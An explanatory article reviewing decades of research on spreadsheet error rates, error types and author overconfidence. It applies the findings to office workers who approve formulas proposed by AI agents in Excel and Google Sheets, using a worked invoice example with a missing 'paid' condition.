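# What research on spreadsheet and end-user programming errors implies for office workers who approve AI agents' proposals

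## What is end-user programming, and what changes when an agent does the writing?

End-user programming means writing a program to get a result for your own work, with little interest in the program itself. Examples include an accountant building a spreadsheet to summarise the month's costs and a sales assistant setting up a rule to file incoming mail. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied such people, largely through their spreadsheets, to find out how often they make mistakes and whether anyone notices. AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting in a user's files and applications. They now write formulas, build automations and clean up data on request, leaving office workers to approve what they used to write themselves. The older research bears on whether those workers can catch ordinary mistakes, though nobody designed it for that purpose.

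*The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering*, by Ko, Abraham and colleagues, defines a program as a collection of specifications that may take variable inputs and that a computing device can execute. By this definition, a spreadsheet formula is a program. Because its inputs can change, the person who writes it decides in advance what should happen to data they have not seen. Adding up a column on a calculator produces a single sum, while typing =SUM(D2:D50) creates an instruction that will run again on whatever D2 to D50 hold next month. Similarly, a mail rule runs on messages that nobody has sent yet, and a macro, which is a stored sequence of steps in an application, repeats those steps on new data. A saved database query for customers over their credit limit may pick out different customers tomorrow.

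Ko and colleagues define end-user programming by its intent, which is to write a program mainly for one's own use. By that definition, even a professional developer counts as an end-user programmer while writing a private script. A narrower definition is more useful for office work. It covers people who write formulas, macros, rules or queries to do their own jobs and are not professional software developers. Ko and colleagues cite a projection that in 2012 more than 55 million people in the United States would use spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers.

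End-user programmers seldom test their work the way developers do, mainly because their priorities differ. Professional developers spend more time testing and maintaining code than developing it, as Ko and colleagues note, and often organise their teams around those activities. For an end-user programmer, the same activities come second to whatever the program is for, such as getting the payroll out.

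Another, less obvious reason is that end-user programmers usually have no written requirements to test against. A test compares what a program does with what it should do, and developers often have the requirements in writing because they are building for someone else. End-user programmers are usually their own customers, so their requirements stay in their heads, change as they work, and sometimes become clear only during building. Ko and colleagues describe the end user's approach to testing as "overconfident" and the professional's as "cautious", though they admit the contrast is coarse.

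This matters mostly because programs written for private use often spread. When people successfully automate their own work, colleagues often start using the result and assume that somebody has tested it, even if the author never did. The programs also grow. One study cited in Ko and colleagues' survey found that typical corporate spreadsheets doubled in size and formula content every three years. Another source cited there describes a Texas oil firm that lost millions of dollars in an acquisition because of an error in one formula.

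Researchers began measuring spreadsheet errors in small laboratory studies in the 1980s. Polly Brown and John Gould, at IBM, had experienced users build spreadsheets from written problems and then counted the mistakes. From the 1990s, Raymond Panko, at the University of Hawaii, ran his own experiments and collected results from other experiments and from audits of spreadsheets in real use. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group (EuSpRIG) has held conferences for academics, auditors and finance staff since 2000. Software engineers also built testing and debugging tools for end users, first for spreadsheets and later for web pages, business processes and the home. By about 2010 there was enough of this work for Ko and colleagues to survey it. Studies of people working with spreadsheet agents are much newer. In one of them, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues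 (2026) tried out an agent at Microsoft that shows a plan before it edits.

### An invoice column and its missing condition

Take a sheet of invoices in which column C holds the date, D the amount and E the status. A manager asks for the amount owed on each invoice, with a 5% fee after 30 days, and the office worker who keeps the sheet hands the request to an agent. The agent proposes a formula for column F:

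`=IF(TODAY()-C2>30,D2*1.05,D2)`

If more than 30 days have passed since the date in C2, the cell shows the amount plus 5%. Otherwise, it shows the amount alone. Suppose it is 1 December, the sheet has four invoices, and "Paid" means settled in full.

| Row | Date (C) | Amount (D) | Status (E) | Formula gives | Really owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 November | 1,000 | Unpaid | 1,000 | 1,000 |
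| 3 | 1 October | 2,000 | Unpaid | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 12 October | 800 | Paid | 840 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 November | 500 | Paid | 500 | 0 |

The formula doesn't use column E. A customer who has paid an invoice for 800 appears to owe 840, and the column adds up to 4,440 when the true total is 3,100. The first two rows are correct, so anyone who checks only those will miss the error.

Panko sorts errors of this kind into three types. An omission error leaves out something the task required. A logic error is a formula based on the wrong mathematics or a misunderstanding of the business rule. A mechanical error is a slip in typing or pointing, such as a reference to the wrong cell.

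The agent's formula contains an omission error, because the task was to show what customers owe and the formula lacks the condition that would exclude paid invoices. One could object that the agent misunderstood the word "owed", which would make this a logic error, and the line between the two is blurry enough that careful people might disagree. What tips it towards omission is the repair. Everything already in the formula can stay, and the fix goes around it:

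`=IF(E2="Paid",0,IF(TODAY()-C2>30,D2*1.05,D2))`

An agent could instead make a logic error in the same sheet. The manager meant a single 5% fee, but the agent might charge 5% for every 30 days that have passed, with `D2*(1+5%*INT((TODAY()-C2)/30))`. The invoice in row 3, which is 61 days old, would come out at 2,200 instead of 2,100. Every cell reference is correct and the formula calculates what the agent intended, but the rule is wrong.

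A mechanical error would be `=IF(TODAY()-C2>30,D3*1.05,D2)`, which takes the amount from the row below whenever the fee applies. Row 2 still shows the correct 1,000, because its invoice is too recent for the fee. In row 3, the copied formula gives 840, but the customer owes 2,100.

The three types of error give a reader different amounts of evidence. The mechanical slip leaves a stray D3 in a formula that otherwise refers to row 2, and the logic error leaves a term that a reader could question. The omission leaves no wrong term to find, so the reader has to think of column E unprompted or check the request for what "owed" includes.

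### Writing, inspecting and judging

Getting the right number into column F can involve three separate jobs. The first is writing, which means turning a need into a formula. The second is inspecting, which means reading the formula for errors rather than judging it only by its results. The third is deciding whether the 840 in row 4 is plausibly what the customer owes.

People can be good at one of these and poor at another. A bookkeeper who cannot read an IF function may well remember that the customer in row 4 paid last week. A colleague from another department who writes formulas all day could check the proposal's syntax and date arithmetic, find them correct, and approve it, with no particular reason to wonder whether the customer had paid.

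Inspecting and judging also differ in the period they cover. Column F depends on TODAY(), so its values can change even when nobody edits the sheet. On 6 December, the invoice in row 2 passes the 30-day mark and its value rises from 1,000 to 1,050. On 21 December, the value for the paid invoice in row 5 rises from 500 to 525. Someone who judged the column by its values on 1 December saw neither increase, but someone who read the formula could have worked out both.

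Someone who builds column F by hand writes the formula and can also do the other two jobs, even if badly. The approver, meaning the office worker who accepts or rejects what the agent proposes, has only the other two. This spares the approver the laborious part, but Ko and colleagues report that end-user programmers often come to understand the constraints on their programs only while writing them. To write the formula, a person has to choose which columns it will use, and making that choice gives them a chance to notice column E. They might still miss it, since people leave things out of their own formulas too. The approver sees a formula for which the agent has already chosen the columns, and nothing in the formula draws attention to that choice.

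Spreadsheets also encourage the approver to do one of the two remaining jobs, judging, more than the other, inspecting. A cell normally displays its value, and its formula appears when somebody selects the cell. The approver therefore judges the values almost automatically when glancing down column F, but has to click a cell deliberately to inspect its formula.

### What the products of late 2026 put in front of an approver

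How much of either job an approver can do depends on what the agent shows on screen and whether it does so before or after the change. The three best-known office agents differ on this.

Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel* describes three modes for Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In chat mode, it answers questions without changing the workbook. In plan mode, it drafts a plan for the user to confirm. In edit mode, the default, it changes the workbook directly while the user watches its reasoning in a side pane and can press a Stop button. Edit mode has no built-in approval step. The invoice formula would already be in column F when the office worker first saw it, and approving it would mean leaving it there.

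Excel has several features that help users find what Copilot changed. Copilot highlights its edits on the grid and marks the tabs of altered sheets in green until the user is done, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Excel (April 2026)* (2026). After that, the user can open Excel's Show Changes pane or ask Copilot what it did. Microsoft's *Review the change history of your workbook with Copilot in Excel* warns that the history may omit edits made through features Excel does not track. In November 2026 Microsoft began to group Copilot's edits in that pane into summary cards for Windows users in its Insiders test programme. The announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026), promises that users can "see at a glance what changed and feel confident in the result". A card that accurately reports a new formula in column F would show the user what changed, but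 would give no grounds for confidence in the result.

Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* warns that Copilot explains its formulas in fluent language but the content can be inaccurate, and it tells users to review and verify anything Copilot creates before relying on it. To reject a change, the user has to undo it or go back to an earlier version of the file. Once someone has saved the change, everybody with access to the workbook can see it, and *Copilot in Excel tips* suggests turning off autosave for people who want to experiment first. Copilot's data-cleaning skill, which Microsoft announced in October, instead lists the problems it has found, such as duplicates or numbers stored as text, before changing anything, and the user selects which corrections to apply.

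Claude for Excel, an add-in from the AI company Anthropic, also shows most of its work after making the changes. According to the help-centre version of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, Claude highlights every cell it updates, adds explanatory comments, and can log its actions on a separate sheet. Claude can also present a plan, but Kumar and colleagues observed in June 2026 that it does so at its own discretion. It stops beforehand in two cases, to warn before overwriting existing data and to ask for confirmation of what a second page, also titled Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, calls a "risky operation". The help centre lists the functions that trigger the confirmation, including WEBSERVICE, which fetches data from the internet, and others that run code or access the file system. The confirmation is meant to guard against malicious instructions hidden in files from outside. IF and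 TODAY are not on the list, so the invoice formula, written into an empty column, would trigger neither the warning nor the confirmation. The approver would first see it as a highlighted column of reasonable-looking amounts.

Google asks for the user's approval earlier, at the planning stage. In April, Google (2026) announced that its assistant Gemini could build and edit whole spreadsheets in Google Sheets. It described an agent that draws up a plan and builds the sheet after the user approves it. According to Google's *Build or edit entire spreadsheets with Gemini in Sheets*, Gemini may ask clarifying questions before the user reviews the plan and an outline of the template. After Gemini acts, the user can click one button to undo its last action and another to see the code behind the output.

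An approver who accepts a plan has not yet done either of the two jobs, because there is no formula to inspect or value to judge. They have only read a description of what the agent intends to do. Such descriptions can be brief by design. Kumar and colleagues instructed their prototype, which led to Copilot's plan mode, to limit a plan to seven one-sentence steps and leave out low-level detail. "Add a column showing the amount owed, with a 5% fee after 30 days" would fit those limits, but it would match the manager's request so closely that the missing condition would be no easier to see than before. Clarifying questions look more promising for this fault, since "Should paid invoices show zero?" would settle it. But Kumar and colleagues' agent asks questions only when it classifies a request as ambiguous, and an agent that failed to account for column E in the invoice formula may not have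 detected any ambiguity.

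## How often are spreadsheets wrong?

Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of the world's spreadsheets, so the estimates come from experiments and audits. In experiments, people build a small spreadsheet for a problem whose answer the researcher already knows. In audits, an outsider checks spreadsheets that an organisation already uses. In both cases, researchers report the cell error rate, which is the share of cells (usually formula cells) that are wrong, and the share of spreadsheets with at least one error. These figures are easy to confuse, but the same set of spreadsheets can have a cell error rate of 2% and errors in 94% of its files.

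### Experiments with a known answer

In Brown and Gould's 1987 experiment, nine experienced users each built three spreadsheets. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 17 (63%) contained errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) points out that the figure drops to 44%, or 12 spreadsheets, if omission errors are not counted. The other five spreadsheets were wrong only because something was missing. The invoice formula that ignores column E would be an error of this kind.

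Panko also pools 14 laboratory studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks, and gets an average cell error rate of 3.9%. He compares this with four large collections of data on professional software, where inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines of code. He concludes that people make mistakes at roughly this rate in any task of similar difficulty, and that spreadsheet programs are not especially to blame.

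The 3.9% is a loose average, though. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2000), an earlier review by Panko, lists experiments that calculated error rates in different ways. Some researchers divided the number of errors by all cells, some by formula cells only, and one pair by only the cells that linked one sheet to another. Two teams counted mistakes before people had a chance to correct them, and one of those teams found a rate of 21%. A simple task about the cost of building two walls, which needed no specialist knowledge, produced rates of around 2%.

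Experience seems to help less than one would expect. On the wall task, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience got 1.1% wrong. Panko reports that the difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 17 experienced students, and a comparison that small could easily miss a real halving of the error rate.

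Researchers dispute how far laboratory findings apply to offices. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson, of Dartmouth College, are the main critics of the older figures. In *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (2008), they warn against inferring office error rates from laboratory ones. A laboratory spreadsheet is small, and one person builds it quickly and rarely uses it. An office spreadsheet is typically large, takes a team a long time to build, and is used repeatedly, which gives people chances to notice and fix mistakes. Finished office spreadsheets should therefore have fewer errors per cell. One clear advantage of laboratory studies is that the researcher knows the right answer and can count every error.

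### From one cell to a whole spreadsheet

A rate of 1% or 4% sounds tolerable until one asks about the whole file. Suppose each formula has a chance *e* of being wrong. It is right with probability 1 − *e*, and if errors strike independently, all *N* formulas are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*N*. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

| Error rate per formula (*e*) | 25 formulas | 100 formulas |
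|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% |

At Panko's laboratory error rate, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas is almost certain to contain a mistake. Even at a quarter of that rate, most spreadsheets of that size would contain one.

The 63% figure depends partly on the assumption that errors are independent. Someone who misunderstands how a late fee works will probably get it wrong in every formula that uses it, and some people are more careful than others. At the same average error rate, this clustering means that fewer spreadsheets contain errors, but those that do contain more of them. Suppose half of the people who build spreadsheets never make a mistake and the other half get 2% of their formulas wrong. The average is still 1%, but the share of 100-formula spreadsheets with an error falls from 63% to 43%.

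Copying matters even more, because it changes what *N* should count. If the office worker fills the invoice formula down 400 rows, column F contains 400 formulas, but the worker only had to devise one, so *N* is close to 1. Panko makes the same adjustment by counting "root" formulas, though he adds that copying introduces errors of its own.

The adjustment is large in practice. In the 50 workbooks described in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (2008), by Powell, Baker and Lawson, the median number of formulas was 1,294. The median number of distinct formulas was 105 by one software tool's count and 193 by another's, because the tools recognise copies differently. If *e* is 1%, at least one error is practically certain when *N* is 1,294, but the chance falls to 65% when *N* is 105. Copying also spreads each mistake to more cells. The errors that the auditors found covered about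 ten cells each on average.

Real spreadsheets can still be large enough for the formula to give worryingly high error estimates. Panko cites a study of 9,120 spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, with more than 20 million formula cells in total, an average of about 2,200 each. The same calculation applies to formulas that an agent writes, but it requires the agent's own error rate, *e*, and all the rates above come from people.

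### Auditors' counts, and the argument over them

Panko pools six sources covering 85 spreadsheets in real use and finds errors in 94% of them. (His text calls these 85 studies, but his table shows they are spreadsheets.) Commercial auditing firms did most of the inspections, which took several days per spreadsheet. Three sources supplied 75 of the 85 spreadsheets: the accounting firms KPMG and Coopers & Lybrand, and Lawrence and Lee's report on a set of project-finance models.

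That 94% is much higher than what older audits found. In 2000, Panko put the share of spreadsheets with errors at 24% across all the audits he then had, and at 91% for those from 1997 onwards. Better methods probably explain part of the rise, as Panko says, but the 24% figure also depends heavily on 273 British tax returns that Butler reported on in 1992. Butler counted only errors large enough to require more tax, and found them in 11% of the files. In 2000, Butler reported on seven more tax spreadsheets, using the same procedure and definition, and 86% had errors. The most likely explanation is the choice of files, since the tax office's procedure was to pick out risky-looking spreadsheets and inspect only those in detail.

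Powell and colleagues reviewed the version of the pool that Panko published in 2005, which covered 88 spreadsheets from seven sources and had an average cell error rate of 5.2%. Three of the sources were unpublished, and most of the seven said little or nothing about how they defined or looked for errors. The most damaging objection is that 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% came from Lawrence and Lee, whose figure of 6.9% was the share of formulas about which auditors had raised "issues" on a first draft. The builders then revised each model six times on average before it was finished. Without those 30 models, the cell error rate falls to 1.3%, based on just 13 spreadsheets.

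The objection weakens the 94% figure much less. Removing the same 30 models from Panko's later pool leaves 55 spreadsheets, of which 50 (91%) had errors. Almost any cell error rate is enough to put at least one mistake in most large files.

The Dartmouth group then ran its own audit, described in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009). The group gathered 50 workbooks from companies, a college, a state agency, alumni contacts and public websites. It asked contributors for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time, and left out very small ones. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. They ran two checking programs over each workbook, looked for cells that broke the pattern of their neighbours, and then read the remaining formulas. They could not question the people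 who had built the workbooks, so they let a suspicious formula pass unless they were sure it was wrong.

They found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas and in 94% of the workbooks. The second figure matches Panko's 94% partly by coincidence, because the largest category of error was hard-coding, which means typing a number into a formula instead of referring to a cell that holds it. The repaired invoice formula hard-codes both the fee and the 30-day limit.

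That formula gives the right amount on every row, but if the company changes its fee, somebody has to remember to edit the column. Auditors using the wide definition could mark all of column F as an error.

When Powell and colleagues counted only the errors they judged to produce wrong results, the error rate fell to 0.87% of formulas and 86% of workbooks. This excluded most of the hard-coding, but not cases such as a model that listed inflation as 4% among its inputs while a formula used 3.5%.

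Error rates varied widely around these averages. On the stricter count, about two-thirds of the workbooks had error rates below 2%, but in the worst one, 17% of the formulas were wrong. The largest workbook held more than 63,000 formulas, nearly a quarter of the total, so its error rate strongly affects the overall rate.

The main objection to the Dartmouth audit is that it was too quick. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the auditors spent a mean of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, including running the software and recording the results. It argues that they may have missed many human errors that software cannot find. The Dartmouth papers partly support this objection. Powell and colleagues call 3.25 hours reasonable for an important spreadsheet, but in the same paper they say an effective audit takes five to ten hours.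 They also say that their error rates are almost certainly underestimates.

It is hard to tell how large the underestimate is. By Panko's count, checkers in experiments catch about 60% of errors on average. If the Dartmouth auditors did equally well, the 0.87% they found would imply a true rate of about 1.5%. Hicks described a very thorough inspection in which a three-person team checked a large capital-budgeting spreadsheet at the telephone company NYNEX and found 45 errors, a similar rate of 1.2%. The best guess is probably that between 1% and 2% of formulas in large, finished workbooks give wrong results. The 5% figure looks too high for these workbooks, though it may suit first drafts. An agent's proposal is closer to a first draft in one respect, since nobody has yet used it and had the chance to notice a mistake.

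### How many errors change a number that matters?

A wrong formula does not always produce a wrong result. To find out how often it does, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, asked five organisations for five volunteers each, and each volunteer supplied one spreadsheet. Two researchers independently audited every file. They then checked each suspicious item with the person who built the spreadsheet, corrected the real errors, and recorded how much the value of the most important affected cell changed.

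The auditors raised 381 issues, but only 117 turned out to be errors once the builders explained their work. This casts more doubt on audits that count issues. If the same proportion held for Lawrence and Lee's drafts, the 6.9% figure would fall to about 2%.

Of the 117 errors, 47 did not change any result. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to hold the same value as the right one. Such an error could still alter a result later, if one of the two values changes. The other 70 errors altered a result, and most of the changes that the researchers could express as a percentage were below 10%. Four were above 100%, and the largest change in dollars exceeded $100 million.

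Errors were again unevenly spread. Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had none, including all five from a small consulting company, while two spreadsheets from another organisation contained 66 of the 117 errors. The stakes did not seem to explain the difference. A medical practice scheduled staff with an almost perfect spreadsheet, although a mistake would have done little harm. A financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that the researchers found error-prone and hard to understand.

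In the researchers' table, 11 of the 25 spreadsheets (44%) contained an error that changed a number. That is less than half the headline figure from the pooled audits. Comparing the audits shows how much the error rate depends on how each one defines an error and which files it examines.

| Audit | Spreadsheets | What counted as an error | Share with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1992 | 273 | Extra tax due | 11% |
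| Butler, 2000 | 7 | Extra tax due | 86% |
| Coopers and Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | Result off by at least 5% | 91% |
| Powell and colleagues, 50 workbooks | 50 | Wrong results and poor practice | 94% |
| The same 50 workbooks | 50 | Wrong results only | 86% |
| Powell and colleagues, with the builders' help | 25 | Error confirmed by the builder | 64% |
| The same 25 spreadsheets | 25 | Error that changed a number | 44% |

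The Coopers and Lybrand row is unusual in combining a strict definition of error with a very high rate. Its spreadsheets were probably large and complicated, since somebody presumably thought them worth an accounting firm's time. The sample of 25 volunteered spreadsheets is skewed toward a lower rate, because the researchers asked for files that their builders understood well, and people may not volunteer work that embarrasses them.

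We learn little from either group about the small sheets office workers put together in ten minutes. Powell and colleagues believe such spreadsheets are very common but excluded them. A small sheet has fewer formulas to get wrong, but it may also get less checking.

### What kinds of mistake people make

In one experiment by Panko and Halverson, 45% of the errors were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In another, by Panko and Sprague, logic errors made up a similar 44%, but only 3% were mechanical and 53% were omissions. Panko attributes the extra omissions to the wording of the second task. It described crews of two working three eight-hour days on each wall, and almost all the omissions came from forgetting to multiply by the number of crew members, days or hours. The 53% therefore reflects that wording more than it reflects spreadsheets in general, although ordinary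 requests, like the manager's for the invoice column, can also contain several conditions.

Audits have produced very different results. Among the errors that produced wrong results in the 50 Dartmouth workbooks, 49% were references to the wrong cell, 32% were logic errors and only 2.5% were omissions. Office workers may leave things out more often than that last figure suggests. Powell and colleagues used "omission" for a formula that goes wrong because one of its input cells is blank, which is much narrower than Panko's meaning. An auditor who has only the spreadsheet also has little way of knowing what its builder was supposed to include, whereas in the laboratory the written problem supplies that information. The original invoice formula, which has no blank inputs and no wrong references, could have passed the Dartmouth audit as correct.

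Typing mistakes account for fewer spreadsheet errors than people might expect. Powell and colleagues list 17 errors from Brown and Gould's experiment, 15 of which led to wrong numbers. Of those 15, 11 were in formulas and three were typing mistakes.

### Counts since 2020

Recent work has added little to these rates. The 94% reappeared in a press notice, *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024), about research led by Pak-Lok Poon, but it is most likely the old pooled figure rather than the result of a new audit. *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022) describes an audit by software in one organisation and suggests that about 1,990 cells may contain undetected errors. That number comes from applying Panko's published rate to the organisation's cells, so it isn't evidence for the rate. The software did flag errors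 in 24 of 281 nested IF formulas, the same type as the repaired invoice formula.

*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) examines EuSpRIG's archive of "horror stories", a collection of press reports of spreadsheet failures. The archive misses errors that drew no attention and errors that someone caught in time. Its stories show what a bad spreadsheet can do, but they can't give an error rate because there is no count of harmless spreadsheets to compare them with. For error rates, the paper relies on Panko and the Dartmouth audits, both from 2008.

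A new experiment, *Kale* (2026), reports much higher error rates. It compares an experimental spreadsheet system with Sheets on tasks built around five specific risks. On four of the risks, between 30% and 83% of Sheets users made the expected error, and on the fifth nobody did. *Kale* calls these rates orders of magnitude larger than Panko's 3.9%, though the ratios run from about 8 to 21. The comparison is also uneven, because *Kale* measures how often people make an error on a task designed to invite it, while Panko's figure is the chance that an average cell is wrong. The experiment does show that a few operations are far more error-prone than the average suggests.

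The largest recent counts are of errors in data rather than formulas. Excel can turn some gene names, such as MARCH1, into dates when someone types or imports them. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) used software to scan the supplementary files of scientific articles from 2014 to 2020. They found such errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 articles with gene lists in Excel (30.9%). An earlier scan of 18 journals, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, had put the share at 19.6%. Some of the increase comes from better scanning software, which also recognised dates that Excel had stored as five-digit numbers. *Gene Updater*, which describes a tool for repairing the names, reports date errors in 28 of 81 files with gene symbols published in June 2022.

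These scans avoid some of the problems of the older audits, because nobody volunteered the files and an error is clearly defined as a gene name that has changed into something else. But they cover only one kind of mistake, and they count articles or files, so their percentages can't be compared directly with a cell error rate. Still, the errors were in published articles, whose authors had good reason to get the data right.

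### When a wrong number reaches a decision

Even an error that changes an important figure may do no harm if the person reading it has other information. Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005), in *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, government and non-profit organisations. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors. The two most common complaints were inaccurate data, mentioned by 76%, and errors inherited from reused spreadsheets, mentioned by 49%. One large non-profit had for several years calculated returns with a faulty worksheet, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

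Of the 44 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 saw spreadsheet errors as a significant threat to decisions. Of the other 19, nine did not use spreadsheets very directly for decisions. The remaining ten did, and knew about the errors, but were not particularly worried.

Their reasons are understandable. A spreadsheet often supplies background, such as the size of a budget, which people then weigh with everything else they know. One financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision". Of the 45, 43 used what they called the sniff test, a quick look at whether the bottom-line figures seem reasonable, and many trusted it. But one analyst found a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a presentation to the board, after the error had passed many such tests.

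The interviews cannot show how often errors lead to bad decisions, because Caulkins and colleagues recruited people mainly through personal contacts and relied only on their accounts. An executive who never discovered an error could not have reported that it led to a bad decision.

They did find that later judgement offers little protection in one kind of work, where spreadsheets produce bills or payments automatically and so in effect make the decision. One health insurer automatically reimbursed too much because a database changed its units for prescription pills and the spreadsheet did not match. The invoice column could easily fall into this group. If the amounts in column F go straight onto customers' statements, people who have already paid will be billed again unless the approver notices the mistake first.

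## How sure are authors that their spreadsheets are right?

How hard people look for a mistake depends partly on how likely they think one is, so authors who overrate their work will stop checking too soon. Researchers call people well calibrated when they are right as often as they expect to be, and overconfident when they are right less often than that. Telling which they are takes many spreadsheets, because a person who sees a 10% chance of an error in one spreadsheet, and turns out to have made one, may just have been unlucky.

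The earliest evidence comes from Brown and Gould, whose nine experienced users all made at least one error but on average rated themselves "quite confident" in their spreadsheets, or 4 on a scale of 5. That rating can't be compared with their actual error rate because a 4 doesn't correspond to any known percentage chance of an error. Panko (2003) avoided this problem in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* by asking people for a probability.

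### Asking for a number

In Panko's first experiment, 80 business students specialising in information systems worked on a company's two-year income forecast. All had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them heavily. Panko excluded accounting and finance students because they knew too much about income statements. He randomly assigned 35 students to work alone and 45 to work in groups of three. Afterwards, he asked each student to estimate the percentage chance that they or their group had made an error.

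| | Average guess, own spreadsheet | Median guess, own spreadsheet | Average guess, others working the same way | Spreadsheets actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 18% | 10% | 22% | 86% |
| Groups of three | 13% | 5% | 21% | 27% |

All 35 people who worked alone gave a figure below 86%, the share of them whose spreadsheets were wrong. Panko counts them all as overconfident, which goes slightly too far, since five had built a correct spreadsheet and had good reason to be confident. But the gap between 18% and 86% is far too wide to be explained by the small sample. With 30 failures out of 35, the true failure rate on this task is very likely between 70% and 95%.

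The result for the groups is much less certain. There were only 15 groups, so 27% means four wrong spreadsheets, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. The groups' average guess of 13% falls inside that range. Panko reports their overconfidence as statistically significant, but his test treats the 27% as if it were known exactly. The group results do show that people can build much better spreadsheets without feeling much surer of them.

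Panko later showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got it right. Well over half did, even though they had just learned that about six in seven of them had failed. (The 2003 paper gives the successful share as 18%, but Panko's earlier report of the experiment gives 14%, which fits the 86% failure rate.) A show of hands in front of classmates is a crude measure, and some students may have raised a hand because they did not want to look like failures.

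### Warning people before they start

In the second experiment, Panko tried to lower students' confidence in advance. He had usable data from 55 students, who each built two spreadsheets in random order. One was the cooker forecast, made harder by adding an equipment purchase, and the other was the simple wall task from his earlier experiments. Before starting, 28 of the students read in bold type that 80% of earlier students had got the cooker task wrong and 40% the wall task. The other 27 received no such warning. All of them estimated their own chance of an error before and after building.

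| | No warning (27 students) | Warning (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of own error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Expected chance of own error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Expected chance of error by others, after building | 23% | 40% |
| Cooker spreadsheet wrong | 85% | 68% |
| Wall spreadsheet wrong | 52% | 46% |
| Both spreadsheets right | 7% | 25% |

The first three rows average the two tasks. The warning clearly made students less confident at the outset (p = 0.008), but by the time they had finished building, the difference had shrunk to 12 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.07). Most of the remaining difference came from the cooker task, where warned students still expected errors much more often than the others (52% against 30%). On the wall task, the figures were 34% and 31%.

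The students may not have reasoned from the numbers Panko gave them. Before building the wall spreadsheet, the warned group put their chance of an error at 53%, higher than the 40% they had just read. The bold type may have made them wary, and some may have given higher figures because they could see what the experimenter expected.

The share of students with both spreadsheets right rose from 7% to 25%. The paper's text gives the significance level as 0.40, which is almost certainly a misprint for the 0.040 in its table, since the reported z of −1.78 corresponds to about 0.04 when testing only for an improvement. A level of 0.40 would mean that a difference this large would turn up by chance in 40% of such experiments even if the warning did nothing, so the result would be no evidence that the warning helped.

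Even the corrected figure slightly overstates the strength of the result. Panko had predicted an improvement, which is the usual justification for a one-sided test, but a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.075, above the customary cut-off of 0.05. The percentages represent two students out of 27 and seven out of 28. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.08 one-sided and 0.14 two-sided. The evidence leans towards the warning having helped, but different results from a few students could reverse that.

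The size of the effect also depends on what one counts. If one counts correct spreadsheets instead of students who got both right, the percentages imply 17 correct out of 54 (31%) without the warning and 24 out of 56 (43%) with it. That gain is much smaller than a tripling, and the difference was not statistically significant on either task alone. Panko's later descriptions are also more modest. The abstract of a later version, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, says only that the warning "reduced errors somewhat", and an even later paper calls the reduction minimal. Adding a line of bold type takes almost no effort, so even a small effect would be worth having, but three-quarters of the warned students still got at least one spreadsheet wrong.

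### Where the confidence comes from

Panko offers several explanations, some better supported than others. The most basic is that people notice few of their own errors, which Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, calls "error blindness". Authors correct the errors they spot, such as a wrong cell reference, but have no memory of the ones they miss, so when they look back on their work, it seems to have fewer errors than it does.

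Panko connects this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, when the right answer is five. The wrong answer feels as certain as a right one, because fast thinking produces no sense of how well founded its conclusions are. Somebody writing the invoice formula could likewise feel that "add 5% after 30 days" is complete, with no sense of having left out the status column. This explanation is plausible, but most of the support for it comes from research outside spreadsheets.

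Catching some of their errors may make people more overconfident, by convincing them that they are good at catching errors. Panko cites a simulator study in which experienced ships' officers repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels, and gained confidence in their skills each time they avoided a collision. His second experiment fits this pattern. Across both groups, students' expected chance of an error fell from 49% before building their spreadsheets to 38% afterwards, although the actual failure rates were higher than either figure. But Panko did not track which students had found and fixed mistakes, so finishing with a reasonable-looking income statement on the screen could have reassured them just as well.

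Psychologists have also found that confidence falls much less than accuracy as tasks get harder, which they call the hard-easy effect. The unwarned students, for example, got the cooker spreadsheet wrong 85% of the time and the wall spreadsheet 52% of the time, yet after building them they put their chance of an error at 30% for the cooker and 31% for the wall. If office workers are similar, their confidence will be a poor guide to which of their spreadsheets most need checking.

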